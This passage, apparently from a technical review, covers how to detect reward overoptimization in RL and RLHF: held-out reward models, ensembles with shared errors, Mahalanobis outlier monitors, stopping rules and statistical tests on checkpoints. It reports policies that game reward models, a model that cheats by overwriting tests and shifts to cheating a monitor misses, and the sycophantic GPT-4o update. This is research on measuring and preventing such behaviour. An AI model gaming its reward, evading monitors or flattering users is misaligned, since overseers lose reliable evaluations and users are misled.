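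The policy in ME-TRPO also trains on the networks that vote, so they are not held out. The vote can detect a policy that exploits one or two networks and does worse in the rest, but not one that exploits an error common to all of them. Kurutach and colleagues had also tried checking the policy in a single network from starting states not used in training, but this was not enough because the network tended to make the same mistakes from the new states. In a run with one network on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the estimated return rose by the end of each round of policy updates while the real return fell.

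They then compared the vote with other ways of ending a round, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. The alternatives included the estimate from one network, a fixed count of 5 or 50 updates, and the policy's return in the real environment. The vote performed well across the test tasks. The right fixed count also did well, but someone had to find it.

Surprisingly, checking the real return was not the best way to decide when to stop. It stopped the updates too cautiously, so the policy explored less and the next dynamics models had poorer training data. In ME-TRPO, as in MBPO, a slightly overoptimized policy has some value because it produces data that correct the models' errors. That benefit disappears once data collection ends, so the result is not a reason to skip checking a final policy's real return.

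The vote has its own settings (the 70% threshold, the five updates between votes and the 25 updates of patience), although Kurutach and colleagues claim as an advantage that it adds none. They also found that performance improved as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, but the larger ensembles changed the training as well as the vote, so this comparison doesn't isolate the vote's contribution.

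### A reward model that the policy never trains on

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized language models against the first reward model and held out the second, using it only to score the results. They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

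The two scores agreed closely at first. In one set of runs, they did so for about 150,000 training samples, after which the training reward model gave the higher average score. The scores eventually diverged in every case, but larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models ended up scoring poorly on the largest held-out model.

Splitting the data leaves fewer comparisons for the proxy that the policy trains on, but the effect may be small. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, with p = 0.01, halving 300,000 comparisons lowers the ceiling on the true gain from 4.2σ to 4.0σ.

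*Dataset Featurization* (2025) applies a similar test to best-of-n sampling, with two preference models fitted to separate subsets of the same dataset. On SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, a significant gap between the models' scores appeared at about n = 4. On Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, the gap was small and appeared only at higher n.

A gap between the proxy score and the held-out score means that part of the proxy's gain is false, but the true objective may still be improving. A peak in the held-out score is therefore a better reason to stop than the gap. The stronger judge's score peaked in this way in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone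 continuously raised the reward model's score, but performance on external benchmarks eventually declined.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of the second model. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, the held-out reward model caught needless refusals on a dataset that included harmless questions, but not on one of harmful requests, where refusing is the right response. A team that monitored only the harmful requests would have missed them.

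### How much of the gap a held-out proxy shows

Bai and colleagues call their test inconclusive because both reward models may fail in the same way. To see how much this matters, suppose the true value of an output has a variance of 1, and each of two proxies equals that value plus an error shared by both proxies and an error of its own. Each error has a variance of 0.5. The true value and the errors are all independent and normally distributed, so each proxy has a variance of 2.

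When selection raises the training proxy's average score by 1, the average of any other quantity rises by its covariance with the training proxy divided by the training proxy's variance, which is 2. The true value has a covariance of 1, so it rises by 0.5. The held-out proxy has a covariance of 1.5, because it shares some of the training proxy's error, so its score rises by 0.75. The training score therefore rises by 0.5 more than the true value, but the team sees a gap of only 0.25 between the two proxies.

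The table shows how the result depends on how much error the two proxies share, with the total error variance fixed at 1.

| Common part of the error variance | Rise in held-out proxy | Rise in true value | Visible part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | All |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.50 | Half |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | None |

Adding more held-out proxies of the same kind would not help. The average score of a hundred such proxies would still rise by 0.75, because averaging cancels only the errors specific to each one, and selecting on the training proxy did not exploit those errors.

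In this example the true value never falls, so there is no reason to stop. Suppose instead that it follows the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the divergence. Suppose also that the held-out proxy misses half of the loss b·d². The held-out score is then d(a − b·d/2), which peaks at d = a/b, while the true value peaks at d = a/(2b). A team that stopped at the held-out peak would be at four times the best divergence, where the true gain is back to zero.

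A held-out score can also peak too early. If the policy finds good outputs unlike anything in the held-out proxy's training data, that proxy may score them too low.

### Where shared errors come from

To see how similar the errors of real reward models are, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between models of the same size. They fine-tuned each model five times on the same task data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

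The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed under best-of-n sampling, where the outputs that one reward model ranked highest received lower scores from the others. The drop was significantly larger when the other reward models came from a different pretraining run. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 outputs more than half the time.

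A held-out reward model reveals less of the overoptimization when it comes from the same pretraining run as the reward model used for training. Bai and colleagues built both of their reward models from base models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the test may have understated overoptimization.

Reinforcement learning also made reward models disagree more about the policy's outputs, especially when the penalty on divergence was weak. Growing disagreement could therefore serve as a warning of over-optimization. Averaging several reward models can also reduce the harm. In these experiments, ensembles of five were more robust than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs were the most robust.

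Some errors survived even then. Policies optimized for factual summaries wrote too little, those optimized for summary quality wrote too much, and assistants optimized for helpfulness overused formulaic answers. Every reward model in the ensemble had similar faults, so their disagreement didn't reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that earlier work by Coste and colleagues, which argued in 2023 that ensembles effectively mitigate overoptimization, used synthetic labels instead of human ones. If the labels come from the model that also represents the true objective, they can't contain a bias for the whole ensemble to learn.

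### What disagreement cannot reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can identify an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge scores long answers one point too high. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the judges were right. Only information from outside the panel can distinguish the two cases.

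Disagreement among the judges measures only their separate errors. With four judges like the proxies in the earlier example, the scores for an output have an average variance of 0.375 around their mean, and this would be the same if the shared error had a variance of 50 instead of 0.5.

Shared errors also limit the benefit of optimizing against an average of several judges. If the errors are normal with mean zero and their average has variance v, the score of the best of n outputs exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·log n) on average. For n = 1,000, this bound is 3.7 with one judge from the example, 2.9 with four, and still 2.6 with a hundred, because v can't fall below the shared variance of 0.5.

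In Afrin and Shihab's experiment with real models, a panel of four judges reduced the error about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. If the judges' errors are equally large, this implies a correlation of about 0.56 between any two judges' errors, close to the 0.5 in the example. The real correlation could be lower, because the errors were measured against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

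A team could avoid this distortion by calculating the judges' errors against each of two outside measures of quality, then taking the covariance between the two sets of results. If the two measures err independently of each other and of the judges, their noise cancels and the true size of the shared error remains. Afrin and Shihab confirmed this in simulation. On real maths problems they had 80 pairs of answers, too few to put a useful limit on the error, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

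Independent measures can also be hard to find. Two held-out judges from different model families ranked answers to maths problems somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one judge ranked high tended to rank low with the other. A team using these judges to monitor open-ended training could get two quite different stopping points.

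Averaging judges helped somewhat. When a small language model produced 32 answers to each maths problem, five judges together chose a correct answer 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average. Few of the model's answers were correct, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

### Watching for unusual outputs

A team can also check whether the policy's outputs still resemble the reference policy's, rather than using a second model to judge their quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds this check into a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers and calculates the reward from that list. Training favors lists that predict human preferences and penalizes other information about the response, which should filter out irrelevant features such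 as length.

The check compares a new response's list, s, with the lists for the reference policy's responses, which have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. Suppose the list has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 among the reference responses. A response that differs from the mean by 5 in the first number is 5 units away, but one that differs by 5 in the second is only 0.5 units away.

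If the reference lists follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in the list. Miao and colleagues flag a response when less than 1% of reference responses would be expected to lie at least as far away. With two numbers per list, the threshold is a distance of about 3. They call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis outlier probability. It should be near 1% for the reference policy and rise as the trained policy's outputs become unusual.

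In training runs with four language models, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Across 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had much larger distances than the other responses. But GPT-4 checked only for severe repetition, excessive caution and irrelevant content, so the result provides little evidence about subtler faults, such as a confident answer with a small factual error.

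Miao and colleagues also used the share of outliers to stop training early. They optimized the open language model Llama2-7B against a standard reward model and used InfoRM only to monitor it. According to GPT-4's comparisons on two sets of prompts, early stopping substantially improved the final policy and did better than training with a KL penalty. The paper doesn't give the share of outliers at which training stopped, so another team would have to choose its own threshold. The team would also have to train InfoRM, because outliers inside a standard reward model did not reliably indicate exploitation.

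This method assumes that unusual outputs are bad, rather than that two proxies make different mistakes. It could therefore raise a false alarm when a policy discovers a better style of answer, or miss a policy that exploits the reward model with ordinary-looking answers. InfoRM also learns from the same kind of human comparisons as the reward model it monitors, so its list of numbers may omit a fault that the people making the comparisons overlooked.

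### How accurate a detector has to be

A detector's overall accuracy matters less than whether its errors follow a pattern. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a language model on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They penalized the model whenever a monitor detected cheating. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it prevented cheating. Simulated monitors that gave random wrong answers 10% or 30% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

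The policy can't learn to exploit random errors, because they have no pattern. Random errors also do little harm to a stopping rule that tracks the share of flagged outputs. A detector that is wrong at random 10% of the time flags 14% of outputs when the policy cheats on 5% of them, and 50% when it cheats on half. If the detector is wrong 30% of the time, the figures are 32% and 50%, a difference that would still be clear from a few hundred outputs.

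A detector that is right 95% of the time but always misses one kind of cheating can be much worse than its accuracy suggests. If the policy switches to that kind, the share of flagged outputs may fall while cheating becomes more common. This can happen even when the detector only monitors training, because the main reward may favour the kind it misses. When the detector's verdict is part of the reward, training directly encourages the switch.

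### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Adding a held-out proxy to the reward can improve the reward, but the proxy then no longer works as a monitor. In the example where half the error variance is common, suppose the policy trains on the average of the two proxies. When that average rises by 1, the true value rises by 0.57, compared with 0.50 when training on one proxy. But both proxies now rise by 1, so no gap opens between them even though each overstates the true gain by 0.43.

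The user ratings in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had the same double role. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score creates a weaker form of the same problem, because the best score is partly luck, and luck contributes more as the team compares more checkpoints.

Miao and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance as a training penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. With this penalty, the share of outliers stayed low throughout training. They present this as further evidence that the penalty prevents exploitation, but training directly reduced the distance that determines the share, so one would expect a low share whether or not the penalty prevented exploitation.

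GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence because they were not part of the reward. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the policy trained with the penalty won 39.2% of the comparisons, the policy trained without it won 16.3%, and the rest were ties. These figures are for Llama2-7B, with InfoRM as the reward model for both policies.

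## How often must the true objective be checked, and when is a decline real?

Held-out proxies and off-policy estimates are easy to compute, but they can share the errors that a policy exploits. A team with the budget will therefore also check the true objective a few times during training, for instance by asking people to compare the policy's answers with the reference policy's. When the score drops, the team has to judge whether the policy has become worse or the drop is due to chance.

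### Stopping after two declines

*EvalStop* treats deciding whether a decline is real as a detection problem. Its rule counts successive declines in a training job's evaluation score, and any score that isn't lower than the previous one resets the count to zero. When the count reaches two, the scheduler ends the job, frees its processors for other jobs and keeps the best checkpoint.

The evidence comes from a simulator that runs 200 jobs with each of five random seeds. In the main test, 80% of the jobs are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. In 60% of these RLHF jobs, the score peaks between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then drops by 0.1 to 0.3. The other 40% are healthy, meaning the score rises until training ends. The simulator adds random noise to the scores and evaluates each RLHF job after every 15% of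 its training.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 50% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing jobs that the rule stopped. A fixed stopping time saves the most compute, but only because it also ends healthy jobs. The training loss helps little in telling the two kinds of job apart because it levels off at about the same time in both.

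The false-positive rates in the table look too low. A fixed stopping time ends every healthy RLHF job, so its rate should be 100%. The calculation apparently also counts other types of job, which a fixed stopping time never ends. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, the rate for two successive declines would be about 2.3%, which is still low.

More frequent checks save more compute:

| Interval between checks | Planned compute saved | Reduction in average completion time |
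|---|---|---|
| 5% of training | 24.1% | 22.8% |
| 15% of training | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| 30% of training | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Suppose the score peaks at 65% of training. With checks every 5%, the second decline comes at 75%, and the rule saves the last quarter of the run. With checks every 15%, the declines come at 75% and 90%, so the rule saves only the last tenth. With checks every 30%, the run ends before a second decline can appear. But *EvalStop* gives no false-positive rates for intervals other than 15%, so some of the savings at 5% may come from ending healthy jobs.

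### False alarms on a flat curve

These results depend on simulated curves built either to peak and fall or to keep rising. *EvalStop* acknowledges that both shapes are idealized and names a replay on real training records as the main missing test. The simulated drops are also large compared with the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, drops of 0.1 to 0.3 are two to six times as large, and precision is 91%. At 0.12, precision falls to 81% and recall to 70%.

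The true score can also level off in real training runs. If it is flat and the noise is independent from check to check, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of showing two successive declines. The chance of this happening somewhere in the run is about 60% over seven checks and about 97% over 20, so checking more often produces more false alarms.

Waiting for three successive declines reduces these chances to about 14% and 47%. But in the simulator, it reduced the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, so the rule missed more than a third of the overoptimizing jobs. When the rule required four declines, it stopped only two jobs, because few had enough checks left after the peak.

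Stopping on a false alarm saves compute and does no harm if the true objective would have stayed flat, but it loses further gains if the policy was about to improve again. A team can reduce that risk by pausing the run instead of ending it, collecting more comparisons for the checkpoints in question, and resuming if the decline disappears.

The rule also ignores the size of a decline. It would end a job with scores of 70.0, 69.9 and 69.8, but not one with scores of 70, 60, 61, 51 and 52. Prechelt's rule, which compares each score with the best so far, handles both cases better if the team accounts for noise when setting the tolerated drop.

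### How many comparisons a decline requires

Suppose a team measures a win rate p at two checkpoints, using n independent comparisons for each. The difference between the two measurements has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/n. To detect a true fall of δ with 80% probability, while raising a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, the team needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p)/δ².

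The two numbers in the bracket are the normal distribution's cut-offs for 5% and 20%. Near a win rate of 50%, detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 1,240 comparisons per checkpoint, and detecting a fall of 2 points takes about 7,700. With 100 comparisons per checkpoint, a fall would have to be nearly 18 points to be detected as reliably.

A small decline matters less when the curve is flat near its peak. Suppose the win rate follows the reinforcement learning formula of Gao, Schulman and Hilton and peaks at 70%, a gain of 20 points over the reference policy. At twice the peak's divergence, the win rate has dropped by 1.5 points, which would take about 11,000 comparisons per checkpoint to detect. At four times the peak's divergence, it has dropped by 7.7 points, which would take about 460. A team making about 500 comparisons per checkpoint would therefore miss the start of the decline but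 could catch it before most of the gain was lost.

The same formula suggests how far apart the checks can be. If a team saves and tests a checkpoint each time the divergence doubles, one checkpoint will be within a factor of √2 of the peak's divergence. That checkpoint has at least 98% of the peak gain under the reinforcement learning formula and at least 96% under the best-of-n formula. Seven checks would cover the range from 1 to 64 nats. These figures assume that the run follows one of these smooth curves, which may not be true if the policy suddenly discovers an exploit.

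With a fixed labelling budget, checking more often makes each check less precise. A budget of 15,400 comparisons, split between two checkpoints, can detect a 2-point fall from one to the other. Split across 20 checkpoints, the same budget gives 770 comparisons each, enough to reliably detect only falls of about 6 points or more between any two.

### Using the same prompts and averaging

Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because much of the variation in prompt difficulty cancels when the scores are compared. If the two checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, this pairing reduces the variance of the difference by 80%, and the number of prompts needed to detect a 2-point fall drops from 7,700 to about 1,550.

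Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in the answers, since a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two kinds of noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference is about 11 percentage points with unpaired results, about 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers per problem. Averaging is easy when software grades the answers, but human judges have to grade every extra answer.

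Even a precise measurement can show a real decline that doesn't last. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of language models with one billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. More test questions would not remove variation caused by small changes in the model between checkpoints.

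Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces both problems. Wang compared two training runs on 500 software tasks, using paired results. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with a single checkpoint from each, and 3.5 with results averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. But for early stopping, a five-checkpoint average has the drawback of showing a peak later and less sharply.

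### Testing the same difference repeatedly

The 5% false-alarm rate in the calculation above holds for a single test at a sample size chosen in advance. A team that checks the results as they arrive, and stops when they seem conclusive, has a higher rate because each check can produce a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates tosses of a fair coin and tests for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. At least one of the five tests gives a false alarm in 16.5% of runs. With unlimited data and a test after every observation, a false alarm becomes certain, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out for online experiments.

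Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate language models and examined the results 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

Their remedy is a test that remains valid however often someone looks at it. Applied to two checkpoints, it works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction λ of it, on each new prompt, that the older checkpoint will score higher than the newer one. With scores between 0 and 1, each prompt multiplies the gambler's wealth by

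1 + λ · (older checkpoint's score − newer checkpoint's score).

If the older checkpoint is no better on average, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth can't be expected to grow. Ville's inequality limits the chance of it ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. The team can therefore check after every prompt and conclude that the policy has declined once the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

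For example, suppose people prefer the older checkpoint's answer in 60% of comparisons, and the preferred answer scores 1 and the other 0. With λ = 0.2, the wealth typically grows by about 2% per comparison and reaches 20 after about 150. The best λ depends on the unknown difference between the checkpoints, so Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who use values of λ from 0.03 to 0.5.

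This guarantee covers repeated looks at one pair of checkpoints, but a training run keeps producing new pairs to test. A team that plans up to 20 such tests can keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% by raising the threshold from 20 to 400. Each test then needs about twice as many comparisons, because the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the threshold, and 400 is 20 squared.

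### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints with 1,000 independent comparisons each. Near a 50% win rate, each score has a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of the 20 scores will overstate the true win rate by about 1.9 standard errors on average, or 3 points. If the team then compares the next checkpoint's score with that highest score, the policy will seem to have lost about 3 points even if its true win rate hasn't changed.

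*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this effect on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Two identical copies of one model, submitted for the study, received scores of 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. In a simulation, a developer who tested 20 variants and published only the best could expect to gain about 50 points, although part of that gain came from real differences between the variants.

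To avoid overrating a checkpoint that scored well by luck, a team can choose it on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* when they trained a language model with RLHF. They saved a checkpoint every 160 batches, or about 20 in a full run, chose the one with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, and then measured its win rate on 1,000 others. Both measurements used a larger reward model in place of human judges, which made them inexpensive. Separate prompts also help when a team tests for a decline, because a lucky score that made the older checkpoint look best should not also count as evidence against the newer one.

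Keeping the policy version with the best measured score is usually better than not checking at all, even though luck inflates that score. Su, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, tested this on 12 simulated control tasks. They trained one policy in the environment with soft actor-critic, then used the recorded data to train another with an offline algorithm. They paused the offline training at intervals to run the current policy in the environment, and at the end they kept the version that had scored best.

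The checks used 50,000 of the million available environment steps, leaving 950,000 for collecting data. This gave a higher average score on all 12 tasks than using all million steps for data and keeping the final policy. The score rose from 80.7 to 111.7 on the Hopper robot and from 72.5 to 103.3 in a large maze, on a scale where 100 is the score of soft actor-critic after 1.5 million steps. On a few tasks, such as opening a door (91.9 to 94.6), the difference was well within the margin of error.

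Those 50,000 steps are only 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, shared among all the versions tested. Such rough measurements were apparently enough because some versions were much worse than others, but they would be less useful for choosing among versions of similar quality.

### Combining a few true labels with many proxy scores

When true labels are expensive, a team can use the proxy to get more information from each one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a small set of true measurements with a large set of predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this method to the difference between two systems, which could be two checkpoints.

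Suppose an AI judge compares two checkpoints on 10,000 prompts and puts the newer one ahead by 3 points. On another 500 prompts, the judge puts it ahead by 4 points, but human raters put it behind by 2. The judge therefore overstates the newer checkpoint's advantage by about 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 3 − 6 = −3. In general, the estimate is

λ · (average judge difference on unlabelled prompts) + average of (human difference − λ · judge difference) on labelled prompts.

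The example uses λ = 1, where λ is the weight on the judge's scores, not the gambler's stake. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the judge is badly biased, provided the labelled prompts are a random sample. Setting λ to zero ignores the judge, and the best value depends on how closely the judge's differences follow the human ones. *PPI++* (2023) gives a way to estimate the best λ from the data.

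With many unlabelled prompts and the best λ, the share of human labels saved is about r², where r is the correlation between the judge's differences and the human ones. That is about half the labels at r = 0.7 but only 9% at r = 0.3.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on data from machine translation competitions. When they used an AI judge's scores alone, the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the judge's scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. With few labels, however, the usual significance test could produce too many false positives. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to see how large a result chance could produce, was more reliable.

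Overoptimization makes the method less efficient just when a team needs it. As the policy exploits the judge's errors, the correlation r may fall, and each check then needs more human labels. The team also has to collect new labels for every checkpoint, because a correction measured early in training would be too small later, when the judge overrates more of the policy's outputs.

The team may still want to check the combined estimate as labels arrive. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines predictions based on earlier models' results with intervals that remain valid at any stopping time. It also uses the predictions to choose which questions to ask the new model.

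### Comparing actual with predicted improvement

Engineers who optimize designs against a surrogate have long used a different kind of check. They let the search move only within a trust region, a limited distance from the current design, and then measure the new design. The measurement gives the ratio

ρ = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

A typical rule halves the region's radius if ρ is below 0.25, doubles it if ρ is above 0.75, and otherwise leaves it alone. The search keeps the new design if it is better and returns to the old one if it is worse.

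In the earlier straight-line example, the surrogate has a slope of 0.75 everywhere, while the true quality x − x²/4 peaks at x = 2. Starting from x = 1 with a radius of 0.5, the search proceeds as follows:

| Move | Predicted improvement | Actual improvement | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.50 | Keep the design and the radius |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.375 | 0.063 | 0.17 | Keep the design, halve the radius |
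| 2 to 2.25 | 0.188 | −0.016 | −0.08 | Return to 2, halve the radius |

With three new measurements, the search stays at the peak, whereas 200 unchecked steps of gradient ascent with the larger step size went as far as x = 8.5. The search lands exactly on the peak only because of the starting point and radius used here. If it had landed on x = 2.4, it would never have moved back, because this surrogate's slope always points to higher x. Engineers therefore usually refit the surrogate with each new measurement to keep it accurate near the current design.

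A team could apply the same rule to a policy by using a divergence budget as the radius. It would optimize the proxy up to the budget, measure the true improvement, and raise or lower the budget for the next round. A ratio ρ below 1 is not in itself a reason to stop. In the earlier example with equal normal noise, ρ would stay near 0.5 while the policy kept improving.

Noise is a bigger problem for policies than for designs with exact measurements. Suppose the proxy predicts a 5-point rise in win rate, and the team uses 1,240 independent comparisons for each checkpoint. The measured rise has a standard error of 2 points, so the ratio ρ has a standard error of 0.4, which is too large to distinguish 0.25 from 0.75. The budget would often move in the wrong direction. The team would need more comparisons, or larger rounds with bigger predicted gains.

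### When the check itself misses the problem

These statistical methods deal with noise, but they don't help if the check measures the wrong thing, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. A larger user trial would have measured the same ratings and usage patterns more precisely, and the result would probably have been just as favourable.

In that case, OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because evaluation and trial results were good, despite some expert testers' doubts. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not explicitly report it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI later said that the launch was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed.

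The changes in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Testing the changes separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

Two days after the full release, wider use had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and later withdrew the update.

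OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also plans an optional early-testing phase for direct user feedback. A few testers' impressions give a poor estimate of a win rate, but they can point to a fault that no existing test covers. The team can then write a test for that fault and run it on the saved checkpoints before choosing one to release.

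## Does a step count or divergence budget carry over to a different optimizer?

Finding a good stopping point takes many measurements of the true objective, so a team will want to reuse it in later runs. But true performance can peak at a different point if those runs use another search method, another learning rate or a larger policy.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal divergence

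Gao and colleagues optimized against the same reward models with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, doubling n adds at most 0.7 nats of divergence. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n to achieve a given improvement, and more before true performance began to fall.

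A divergence budget tuned on one method is therefore probably wrong for the other. The made-up coefficients from the earlier examples illustrate how serious this mistake could be.

| Optimizer | Its own best budget | Gain | The other method's budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 2.78 nats (n ≈ 43) | 0.83 | 7.39 nats (n ≈ 4,400) | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.39 nats | 1.36 | 2.78 nats | 1.24 |

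If each method uses the other's budget, best-of-n loses 40% of its gain and draws 100 times as many outputs per prompt. Reinforcement learning loses only 9%, largely because it stops too early instead of too late. Under both fitted formulas, a budget that is too small loses less of the gain than one that is too large by the same factor. At a quarter of the best divergence, best-of-n keeps 75% of its peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 85%. At four times the best divergence, best-of-n keeps none of its peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 61%.

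### Why equal divergence is not equal optimization

KL divergence counts every change in the policy's outputs, whether or not the change affects the reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly". A policy that always opens this way, and then continues as the reference policy would, has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, but its answers may be no better or worse. Suppose instead that the reference policy replies in the user's language only half the time. A policy that always uses the right language, but is otherwise the same, has a divergence of just 0.69 nats and is far more useful.

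Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it gave consistent results within each method.

Best-of-n wastes little divergence. If proxy scores are normally distributed, best-of-100 uses 3.6 nats and raises the average score by 2.51 standard deviations, close to the maximum of 2.69 given by the √(2K) bound derived earlier. A reinforcement learning run can waste much more, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, and changes that don't increase the reward can accumulate.

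The usual formula for best-of-n also complicates the comparison, because it overstates the divergence when outputs repeat. The error is small when every output is improbable. For example, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives a bound that limits the error to 0.02 nats at n = 100 if no output has a probability above one in a million.

The error can be large for questions with short answers. If the answer that the proxy scores highest has a probability of 5% under the reference policy, best-of-n returns it almost every time once n is large, and the divergence levels off at ln 20, or 3.0 nats. At n = 4,400, the formula gives 7.39 nats. Correcting the formula would make best-of-n look even more efficient relative to reinforcement learning, so the error can't explain the difference that Gao and colleagues found. Still, a team should check the true divergence before applying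 a budget from a best-of-n curve to another method. The paper provides an estimator that needs only n and the reference policy's probability of the selected output.

Aouad and colleagues' formula for how peak performance grows with the number of preference comparisons does seem to hold for more than one method. They repeated their experiment with exponential tilting, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × proxy score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This gives the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach. The formula fitted tilting about as well as best-of-n, explaining 99.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

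However, the researchers applied both methods to the same sampled answers and did not train a policy. The result also concerns the height of the peak, not the budget at which it occurs.

### Gradient optimizers and learning rates

Even within reinforcement learning, the same number of steps can move a policy different distances. Each step computes a gradient, and a gradient optimizer converts it into changes to the policy's parameters. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer described earlier. Muon, a newer alternative, updates each matrix of parameters as a whole and spreads the change more evenly across directions.

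Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on maths problems in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They trained language models for 272 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem. At the same learning rate, AdamW generally moved the policy further from its starting point, as measured by a version of KL divergence. But Muon worked best with learning rates two to four times as high. When each optimizer used its best rate, Muon moved the policy further on both Qwen3 models tested (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), and final accuracy was similar.

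A step count is therefore incomplete without the optimizer and the learning rate. Correcting for the size of individual updates isn't enough, because at equal learning rates AdamW's updates were only 1.1 to 1.4 times as large as Muon's, too small a difference to explain the two- to fourfold gap in their best learning rates.

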